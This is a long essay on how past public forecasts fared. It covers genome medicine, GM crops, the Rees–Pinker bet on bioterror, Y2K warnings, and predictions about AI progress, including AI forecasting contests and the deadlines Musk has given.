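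The number of genes behind a disease helps explain both the successes and the failures. Some hereditary diseases come from a fault in one gene, which gives drug makers a clear target. Most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of genes, each with a small effect on risk. The speakers in 2000 mentioned both kinds of disease as though one advance would deal with them all. Turning even a good target into a medicine takes many years, so the five years Collins predicted between diagnosis and treatment was very short.

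Clinton and Blair repeated what specialists had told them, in grander language and with fewer dates. Collins and Venter also had reasons to be hopeful in public. Collins's project depended on government money, and Venter's company, Celera, planned to sell access to its data.

### Genetically modified crops

Prince Charles, an organic farmer and longtime critic of genetic engineering, made a much darker forecast in an interview with *The Daily Telegraph* in August 2008. He said that relying on one clever piece of genetic engineering after another was guaranteed to cause "the biggest disaster environmentally of all time". His examples were falling water tables in India's Punjab and salty soil in Western Australia. Neither involved genetically modified (GM) crops. Water tables fell in the Punjab because farmers pumped too much water for conventionally bred wheat and rice, and the Australian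 soil became salty because farmers had cleared deep-rooted native plants.

In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of GM crops that drew on more than 900 studies. Its committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they ate very little, and found no difference it could attribute to the crops. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. But it found that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to the chemicals and toxins used with the crops, which it called a major agricultural problem. It also saw no sign that the crops had made American yields grow faster, as many supporters had expected them to.

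Later evidence has followed the same pattern. In 2017, after American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate the weedkiller dicamba, drifting spray damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other soybeans. The damage was serious for neighbouring farmers but far smaller than the disaster Charles described. Farmers worldwide planted about 125 million hectares of GM crops in 2008 and more than 200 million in 2023.

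The disaster that Charles called guaranteed has not appeared, though three decades of planting on this scale have provided plenty of opportunity for it. He set no deadline, so his supporters can still say it is coming.

Supporters of GM crops also made a forecast that failed. In July 2000 *Time* put golden rice on its cover with the claim that it "could save a million kids a year". Two European scientists had engineered the rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The rice's supporters blame activists and regulators for the delay, while critics also point to difficulty breeding varieties that yield well.

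In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a *New Statesman* article, the astronomer Rees and the psychologist Pinker agreed that more than 300 million Americans had eaten GM crops for two decades without harm. Since 2017, they had had a bet with each other about a different danger from biotechnology.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a biological attack or accident ("bioterror or bioerror") would cause a million casualties in a single event. The casualties had to fall within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Rees describes himself as a non-expert on biotechnology. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written two books about the decline of violence and disease, accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

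"Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. "Casualties" included people who needed hospital treatment but not indirect deaths. This was an easier test for Rees to pass than the prediction in his book *Our Final Hour* that such an event "will have killed a million people", as quoted in Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*.

Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe, and that rules to prevent it would be as hard to enforce as drug laws. He later wrote that some better-informed colleagues had thought a disaster even more likely than he did. Pinker replied that a cult in Oregon had poisoned 751 people without killing anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five, and an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union had killed 66. He argued that no such event had come close to a million casualties, and that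 few people both want senseless destruction and have the skill to engineer a deadly germ.

Pinker's last point was a good argument against the threat of terrorism but did not apply to accidents, because a careless scientist can cause harm without intending to. Both men accepted that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that the largest ones are rare but not astronomically rare. Rees therefore thought a long run of good years was a poor guide to the future.

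The bet revealed little about how likely either man thought a disaster was. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires even odds, so Pinker's side made sense for anyone who put the chance below 50%, while Rees's made sense only for someone who put it above 50%, unless he mainly wanted to draw attention to the danger. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

COVID-19 then easily passed the threshold of a million casualties. But the terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from an animal or from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studied related viruses. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

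According to the science writer Matt Ridley, writing in 2024, Rees and Pinker settled on a substitute test for their bet in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, says the criterion came from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Ridley objected that most of the agencies on the list would never take a position. The list included China's agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. If the agencies took no position, Rees would lose whatever the virus's origin.

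The agencies did not make such statements in time, so Pinker won on the agreed terms. He had already written of "my winning the bet" in December 2024, while noting that this did not resolve the scientific question. That month he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a leak more likely than not, so both men believed that Rees had probably been right.

The experts who have studied the origin of COVID-19 most closely lean toward an animal source rather than a laboratory leak. In June 2025, a World Health Organization panel of 27 experts concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested an animal origin (WHO, 2025). It could not rule out a leak, because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about safety in the city's laboratories. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist,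 estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first cluster of cases had formed around a Wuhan market by coincidence, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence and no new intelligence, according to Rutgers. Traders in one play-money prediction market, *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, put the probability of a laboratory origin at about 46–47% in mid-2025.

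This uncertainty also means that settling the bet does not settle who was the better forecaster. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that Rees had put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and Pinker at 5%. Rees's Brier score would be 0.25 whatever the virus's origin. Pinker's would be 0.0025 if the virus came from an animal and about 0.90 if it came from a laboratory. Someone who thinks a leak less than about 27% likely should expect Pinker to score better, and someone who thinks it more likely should expect Rees to.

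### Hope, alarm and the citizens' board

The hopeful forecasts about biotechnology were usually right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about the timing. Blair's expectation about hereditary diseases is coming true, but much later than his audience in 2000 probably imagined. Specialists such as Collins also gave dates that were too early. A reader in 2000 who listened only to the scientists would have avoided some of the politicians' exaggeration but still expected too much by 2010.

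The gap between specialists and others was wider for the alarming forecasts. Vellucci and Charles warned of far more harm than most researchers expected, and that harm has not appeared. Their warnings probably did not prevent it, since the NIH relaxed its rules and farmers planted GM crops over an area larger than Mexico.

A disaster that hasn't happened is still weaker evidence against a forecast than a cure that hasn't arrived. If a test or drug was due by 2010 and was not available by then, the forecast failed. But a disaster with a 3% chance of happening each year has about a 22% chance of not happening in fifty years. The absence of a disaster therefore counts heavily against Charles, who said one was guaranteed, and much less against Rees, who was worried about something rare. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, though, a disaster has already happened.

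The Cambridge board is the best evidence in these episodes that lay people can judge well. Its members knew no more molecular biology than Vellucci when they started, but they spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Before he had seen the board's report, Vellucci said he would vote against the research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA*. The board chose a middle course between a ban and leaving Harvard to regulate itself, and nothing since suggests a ban would have been better.

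The board had to decide whether the research was safe enough to allow and on what conditions, which was not really a forecast because it never had to say how likely an escape was. It also started from guidelines that specialists had already written, so it deserves credit for judging them well and adding sensible protections, not for working out the risks itself. It is also only one board, remembered partly because its decision turned out well. Cambridge would probably have seen no epidemic even without the extra rules, so their value is hard to measure. The board's most useful advantage may have been that it could hear Wald and Meselson disagree at length and question them, which a politician preparing a press release rarely does.

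## Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug

Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug, often called Y2K, had an exact deadline. The deadline passed without a disaster, but people still disagree about whether repairs prevented one or there was never much danger. In *Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin looked back after 25 years and found that almost nobody had changed their mind.

### The fault

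Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored only the last two digits of each year. They expected owners to replace the programs well before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by a special committee of the US Senate. But many owners kept the old programs, and programmers went on using two digits. A program that took "00" to mean 1900 might charge a century of interest or treat a new bank card as expired. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and hospital equipment, because nobody knew how many depended on the date.

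Specialists gave the first prominent warnings. In 1993 the computer consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine *Computerworld*. According to Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, he warned that the faulty dates would cost computer users billions of dollars, which was an underestimate.

### Odds of blackouts and recession

The Senate set up its committee in April 1998 under Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, with the Democrat Christopher Dodd as vice-chairman. At its first hearing that June, Bennett reported that only two of ten large energy companies surveyed had finished checking which of their systems were at risk. Dodd thought the only remaining question about power cuts was "how severe the disruptions are going to be". He also listed an aeroplane, a lift and a hospital as places to avoid at midnight, according to the hearing record, *Utilities and the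 National Power Grid* (1998). CBS News reported that the electricity industry's specialists thought a spreading blackout was conceivable but extremely unlikely.

According to ESJ's *Chicken Little Goes To Washington* (1998), Bennett put the chance of the power grid failing at 100% if the date change came the next day, and at perhaps 40% after 18 months of work. By February 1999 his committee considered a long nationwide blackout unlikely, though it still thought local blackouts were possible. Government Executive's *Expect Y2K glitches, Senators say* (1999) reported that he repeated some economists' view that September that there was "a better than 50 percent chance" of a worldwide recession.

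The best-known of those economists was Edward Yardeni of Deutsche Bank's investment arm. He put the chance of a severe global recession at 30% in the summer of 1997 and at 60% early in 1998, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. In July 1998 he raised it to 70%. Yardeni argued that a breakdown in the flow of information could do as much damage as the oil shortage of 1973–74, and that banks might start the recession early by refusing to lend to unprepared firms.

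Software specialists disagreed about how severe the disruption would be. Ed Yourdon, a respected writer on software engineering, predicted in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut in January 2000", according to the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Yourdon moved to rural New Mexico and co-wrote *Time Bomb 2000*. Norvig predicted in 1999 that the disruption would be "minimal to minor".

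Bruce Webster, who helped run a Washington association of people working on Y2K, gave probabilities for eleven scenarios. In *Darker Than You Think* (March 1999), he lowered his estimate of the chance that America would avoid a recession from about 65% to about 30%. He also expected air traffic to fall to 20% of normal for the first two weeks of January. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson recalled the odds he had given fellow staff at Cambridge University in July 1998, including a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He thought his odds were typical of engineers working on the problem.

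The table shows scores for the forecasts that included a probability. The baseline reflects the nine American recessions that began in the 52 years from 1948 to 1999.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardeni, 1998: severe global recession | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Webster, 1999: American recession | About 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Baseline: American recession starting in 2000 | 17% | No | 0.03 |
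| Bennett, 1998: the power grid fails despite 18 months' work | Perhaps 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Anderson, 1998: serious national disruption in Britain | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Anderson, 1998: no measurable economic damage | 20% | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | 0.64 |

A single question per forecaster is little evidence of skill, but the mechanical baseline easily beat both recession forecasts. Anderson was right to doubt a catastrophe but still expected too much trouble, mainly from business failures abroad.

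Other people correctly expected little trouble. According to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*, John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Y2K council, said before the date change that economists generally expected the bug to cost the United States 0.2% or 0.3% of its output, with no recession. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey published on 3 January 2000, only two of 53 economists forecast a contraction. One was Yardeni, and the other expected a fall in share prices to cause it. The average forecast was about 3% growth, and the economy grew by about 4%.

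Most Americans told Gallup that they expected only minor problems. Harry Browne, the Libertarian candidate for president in 1996, predicted in January 1999 that life would go on. The technology writer Robert Cringely recalled in *Remembering Y2K* (2009) that he made a programme in October 1999 saying Y2K would be no big deal, and that some viewers threatened to kill him. Clifford Stoll, who had been wrong about online shopping in 1995, was also a vocal sceptic and was right about Y2K.

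### January 2000

The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), reported hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked badly for a time. A video shop charged a customer $91,250 because its computer calculated that a tape had been out since 1900, according to *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

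IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K Related Recession Unlikely* (2000) reported that Yardeni said on 3 January that if the next few days stayed smooth, "I'll say I was wrong". Yourdon initially warned that it was too early to judge. Glasner's *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000) reported that he later wrote "I was wrong about Y2K".

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion on the problem, including more than $8 billion by federal agencies. Worldwide estimates in the Senate committee's report range from $320 billion to $500 billion, partly because there was no agreement on what to count. Some of the money paid for new computers that firms would have bought later anyway.

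The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. But Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that repairs had prevented only fairly minor problems and that most of the money was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired their few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

### Self-defeating forecasts

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. Yardeni hoped to give one when he told a 1998 meeting sponsored by the Bank for International Settlements that people might avoid some plausible worst cases by preparing for them. When such a warning succeeds, whether about computer dates or AI, the result looks the same as a false alarm.

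A warning can be about what will happen if nobody acts or about what will happen given what people are likely to do, and a judge needs to know which before scoring it. Bennett gave the power grid a 100% chance of failing if nobody acted and a 40% chance given what people were likely to do. The grid's survival counts against the 40% but can't test the 100%, because the power companies did act. Koskinen made a claim of the first kind after the event, when he said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". What happened in January 2000 can't test that claim either.

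Yardeni knew that repairs were under way when he gave his 70% estimate, but doubted that there was enough time to finish them, so their success counts against his forecast. Yourdon accepted that the same was true of his own prediction. He still thought he had been right about the size of the problem, but admitted that he had been wrong about how likely people were to fix enough of it.

A warning can also cause harm by frightening people. In one poll, 34% of Americans planned to stock up on food and 28% expected to withdraw money from the bank, according to *Most doubt Y2K crisis, but many prepare*. Koskinen feared that such panic could become a self-fulfilling prophecy even if the computers worked.

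### Systems that nobody repaired

The best way to tell whether repairs prevented serious failures or the warnings were a false alarm is to look at systems that nobody repaired. Suppose, using invented figures, that alarmists expect a serious failure in 30% of unrepaired firms and sceptics in 1%. If firms fail independently, the chance that twenty unrepaired firms all avoid serious failure is less than 0.1% on the alarmists' view and about 82% on the sceptics'. We would learn almost nothing from the same result in twenty repaired firms, because both sides expected it.

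Tests before 2000 gave the strongest evidence that some repairs were needed. Bennett described an oil refinery with 90 systems that used microprocessors. The company found detailed documents for 70 of the systems, and 12 of those systems depended on the date. Four failed a test, and any one of these failures would have shut down the plant. At an American power station, engineers set the clock forward to 1 January 2000 and a safety system stopped the generator. When they repeated the test three days later, a different part failed. But Bennett took both examples from published or second-hand accounts, and people are more likely to pass on a dramatic failure than an uneventful test.

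Programmers also found many faults in ordinary software. A software engineer replying to Quiggin's anniversary article said his team had found errors that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Yourdon pointed out that when outside inspectors checked programs that firms had already repaired, they typically found another 100 to 1,000 date errors per million lines of code and rated 30–40% of them as moderate or serious. He offered this as evidence that the problem was real, but it also suggests that programs with many remaining errors could run through January 2000 without causing serious harm.

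Evidence from countries that prepared late supports the sceptics. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems. That November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Japan, China and Venezuela had also started late. All of them entered 2000 about as smoothly as the United States and Britain, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

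The Senate committee gave several explanations. Late starters had learned from others' work and used their tools, and many had simply set their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their local branches, and some utilities had switched to manual operation over the new year. The committee also noted that the United States relied more heavily on computers than most countries.

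Quiggin replied that computers were everywhere in Italy too, and that countries with older systems should have had more date errors, not fewer. He also asked why Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion if borrowing American solutions at the last minute would have been enough.

The number of failures abroad is uncertain. The committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described many. Bennett thought some people were too embarrassed to admit their problems. Hidden billing errors would make countries that started repairs late look better than they were, but no country could have hidden the long blackouts or collapsing banks that the gravest warnings described.

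The White House council had worried about America's 23 million small firms, many of which were not ready, but it received few reports of failures among them. It suggested that firms don't report problems they can fix quickly, and pointed out that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults before 2000 without the public noticing. Quiggin took this as evidence that fixing faults as they appeared had worked.

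Anderson's survey of Cambridge University was the most detailed study of what would have happened without repairs. More than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges checked equipment from office computers to medical devices. Many faulty machines only needed the date reset by hand. Others had to be replaced, including two building access systems, though staff could have fitted an ordinary lock in their place in half an hour. Anderson concluded in December 1999 that none of the faults found would have seriously harmed the university's work if everyone had ignored them until January.

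The survey covered only one institution, which depended on power companies and banks that had made repairs. Manufacturers had already supplied corrected software for the institution's most expensive equipment, such as scanners. Anderson thought the survey showed that small and medium-sized firms faced little danger, but he also thought a large bank might fail.

The alarm about embedded chips was clearly exaggerated. Bennett had repeated estimates that 2–5% of them would fail, but tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin argued that designers could hardly have made devices containing these chips depend on the date, because many would lose the date whenever someone changed the battery.

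There was also evidence before the deadline that a wave of failures was unlikely. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) explained that Y2K worried people more than ordinary bugs because so many systems could fail at once. But Quiggin noted that payroll and accounting programs handle future dates, so their failures should have been spread out over time. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come in 1999, which implied nearly twice as many the following year. Quiggin argued that because nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. This was a strong reason to expect less trouble, though some of the calm in 1999 was the result of repairs.

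Repairs probably prevented costly failures in large payment, benefit and laboratory systems. There is much less evidence that they prevented a collapse. Much of the work on small firms and embedded chips was probably unnecessary. Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

The dispute remains open partly because nobody did the studies that might have settled it. Researchers could have compared similar firms that spent different amounts, or set the clocks forward on unrepaired copies of old programs and recorded how often they failed and how long they took to fix. The official reviews came from the bodies that had called for the repairs, and Quiggin found no serious study of costs and benefits.

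### Borrowed and independent judgement

The senators mostly repeated what specialists had told them, including the chip estimates and the warning that firms without a finished assessment were too late. Their own contribution was to ask companies for information and publish it. Bennett wanted the committee to sound the alarm like Paul Revere without being Chicken Little. Dodd made his own list of places to avoid, which was a poor forecast.

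Yardeni did more of his own analysis, working out how computer failures might spread through trade and lending. The *Communications of the ACM* column argued that he knew too little about software to make any prediction, but Yourdon and Webster knew a great deal about software and did no better. The column suggested that consultants became too pessimistic because clients only called them in when projects had gone badly wrong. Quiggin, an economist, did better partly because he considered how organisations cope with computer failures, which are common.

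Quiggin also thought that few people had a reason to express doubt. A manager who recommended waiting for faults to appear would take the blame if something broke, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing broke.

Some of the warnings also depended on each other, so treating the politicians, the economist and the programmers as independent sources would count some of the same evidence twice. Bennett's committee took its estimates from software specialists and industry surveys. Webster then read the committee's report and more than halved his estimate of the chance of avoiding a recession. Anderson, whose field was computer security, relied on Yardeni for the idea that failures abroad might end the rise in share prices.

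## What public figures predicted about AI progress

Warnings about Y2K all had the same deadline, but people who predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do set their own, and many set none. The table lists fifteen predictions that are definite enough to check, or nearly so. Insiders with a stake in AI are listed last. Bill Gates is among them because he was still advising Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, the company whose progress he was judging. The predictions in the table are well known, so the share that failed doesn't show how often public figures are wrong.

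| Speaker and date | Group | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, 2016 | Non-specialist elite | Autonomous vehicles in operation across the country | 2021 | Mostly wrong |
| Steven Mnuchin, US treasury secretary, 2017 | Non-specialist elite | AI will not take American jobs for another 50–100 years | 2067 at the earliest | Looks wrong already |
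| Philip Hammond, British chancellor, 2017 | Non-specialist elite | "Fully driverless cars" on British roads | 2021 | Wrong |
| Noam Chomsky, linguist, March 2023 | Non-specialist elite | Machine learning's predictions "will always be superficial and dubious" | None | Wrong |
| Nate Silver, election forecaster, 2024 and 2025 | Non-specialist elite | AI needs at least 10–15 years to match superforecasters | 2034 at the earliest | Almost certainly wrong |
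| Tyler Cowen, economist, July 2025 | Non-specialist elite | AI needs 1–2 years to match superforecasters | July 2027 | Right on most tests |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, 2025 | Non-specialist elite | Even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Not due yet |
| Elon Musk, December 2015 | Interested insider | "Complete autonomy" for cars in about two years | End of 2017 | Wrong |
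| Musk, April 2019 | Interested insider | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| Gates, mid-2022 | Interested insider | AI needs two or three years to pass an advanced school biology exam | 2024–25 | Wrong, as it took months |
| Musk, April 2024 | Interested insider | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Wrong on most readings |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | Interested insider | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
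| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | Interested insider | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for code in general |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | Interested insider | AI writes most of the code for Meta's own AI work | October 2026 | Probably right |
| Musk, 2025 | Interested insider | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Due this month |

### Politicians

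Politicians often talk about AI but have made few predictions that anyone can score. Barack Obama's interview with *Wired* in October 2016 is typical. He said the technology for driverless cars was "essentially here", which was a claim about the present. His impression from his science advisers was that machines smarter than people were still "a reasonably long way away", but he didn't say how long. He also expected Americans to spend the next 10 or 20 years debating a universal basic income. They have debated it, but that forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

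Foxx and Hammond both gave 2021 as the date for driverless cars. Ford had promised driverless taxis for the same year, so the two were probably repeating what the industry told them. By the end of 2021, the American public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel only in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, and Britain had no such service. Hammond's forecast was also a government target, but Parliament didn't pass the law that would allow self-driving cars until 2024.

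In March 2017 Mnuchin said that AI taking American jobs was "not even on our radar screen", and the date he gave was so distant that he will probably never have to answer for the forecast. He later explained that he had meant robots like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some of those firms may have been using AI as an excuse, but Mnuchin's forecast is now defensible only if it was limited to such robots.

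In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report which found that AI and automation "could" replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs were at risk. The number and the deadline are precise, but "could" means that no outcome in 2035 will prove the report wrong.

### Chomsky's essay on ChatGPT

Noam Chomsky is one of the most influential linguists of the past century, but he does not do research on machine learning. In March 2023 he published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times* with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who worked on AI for a technology company. They argued that a child learns grammar from very little data because the human mind looks for explanations, while a chatbot finds patterns in enormous amounts of text. They added that an explanation has to rule things out, whereas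 a system that can learn equally well that the earth is flat or round deals only in probabilities. They concluded that such programs had "ineradicable defects".

"The False Promise of ChatGPT," a 2023 New York Times essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, suggested that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that other people can't reason with him. Readers who gave ChatGPT the sentence soon reported that it interpreted it correctly.

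The claim that machine learning's output will "always" be superficial has no deadline, but one counterexample would refute it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, after working on it with the company's model Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed the announcement among that month's AI news. A human took part, but the machine's contribution can't fairly be called superficial.

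Chomsky's deeper claim, that these programs do not reason or use language as people do, may still be true, but he was wrong to infer from it that they could never do work of much depth. The essay correctly said that chatbots could be helpful in computer programming, which it called a narrow domain, but it greatly understated how useful they would become.

### Silver and Cowen on AI forecasters

Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would forecast as well as human superforecasters. Neither researches AI, but Silver is a professional forecaster. In 2024 Silver said it would take at least 10 to 15 years, and Cowen said two to three. A year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), Silver thought his estimate was still about right, and Cowen said one to two years, which he pointed out was "the same prediction".

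Silver thought AI had improved slightly more slowly over the year than he had expected. An AI had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he argued that maths problems are fixed, while the world keeps changing. He pointed out that language models were very bad at poker, where players must adapt to each other, and he doubted that anyone could easily train a model in the general knowledge and rules of thumb that forecasters use.

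Cowen was less impressed by the superforecasters, whom he described as disciplined people with good methods, not Einsteins. He guessed that AI would already match them if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5. He also recalled that he had predicted the Olympiad result a year earlier.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) updated ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on the same kinds of question. Superforecasters were still ahead, but the gap was closing quickly enough to favour Cowen. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) that Tetlock expected AI to catch up "sometime in 2026".

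By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, used several models together and had them search for recent news. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

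The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest. It puts a team of its ten best bots against ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions. According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots could not see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is

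100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the next table converts the average score into a rough gap between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
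| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | About 11% below the professionals' |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | About 9% below |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | About 16% below |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | About 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 1% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About 0.3% below |

When Silver and Cowen spoke in July 2025, the bots had just had their worst result. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals' lead in spring 2026 was too small to rule out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) announced on 1 December that the lead had shrunk again in the summer. Individual professionals still have an edge, though four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

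Bots have also climbed the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. A British company's system came eighth in summer 2025, according to *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025). A bot came third in spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which also reported that Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that summer at only 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the bot companies, regards these tournaments as exhibition matches, not strict tests.

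Silver's supporters could point to problems with ForecastBench. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the old scores are becoming less reliable. Good Judgment also objected that the systems may copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

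A pseudonymous forum post supports the complaint about copying. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. But Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price by August. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so the test can't show that people add anything that AI forecasters lack.

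The Metaculus contest avoids most of these problems because its human forecasts are new each season and hidden from the bots, and the professionals can confer. Its gap between AI and human forecasters is also the smallest. If "as good as" means statistically tied, AI met that standard within Cowen's one to two years. If AI didn't meet a stricter standard until 2029, Cowen would still be much closer than Silver, whose earliest date was 2034.

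Cowen's reasoning also seems to have been roughly right. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind because he now thinks people often use judgement in place of research they have no time to do. An AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour, and once read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

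In spring 2026 the best of Metaculus's own bots, which used a simple 30-line prompt, came 18th out of 173, behind systems that did much more elaborate research. Silver, who knew far more about forecasting than Cowen, may have overestimated how much of his skill was hard to copy.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Their prediction, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, has held up so far. A tie between bots and professionals is consistent with it, but a large lead for the bots would refute it.

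### Elon Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk has been predicting self-driving cars for longer than almost any other executive, and his company, Tesla, sells them. In December 2015 he told *Fortune* that "complete autonomy" was about two years away. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", but it had none in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small number of cars with an employee in each passenger seat.

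Musk's forecasts about AI in general have changed more. In 2023 he expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029, according to Cheddar. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that in April 2024, a year after he founded the AI company xAI, he said AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He was less precise elsewhere in the same interview, saying "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which would extend the deadline into 2026. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", a phrase he had also used about robotaxis.

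Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, rated Musk's forecast "mostly false" and noted that such claims are hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. The models of 2025 were already better than most people at some intellectual tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Musk could make a stronger case with the models of late 2026, but his forecast was for 2025.

Bill Gates underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. He thought this would take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. Gates acknowledged the error himself in 2023. Some bold forecasts by industry insiders did well, including one by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who in 2025 expected world-class AI mathematicians within about a year.

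### AI-written code

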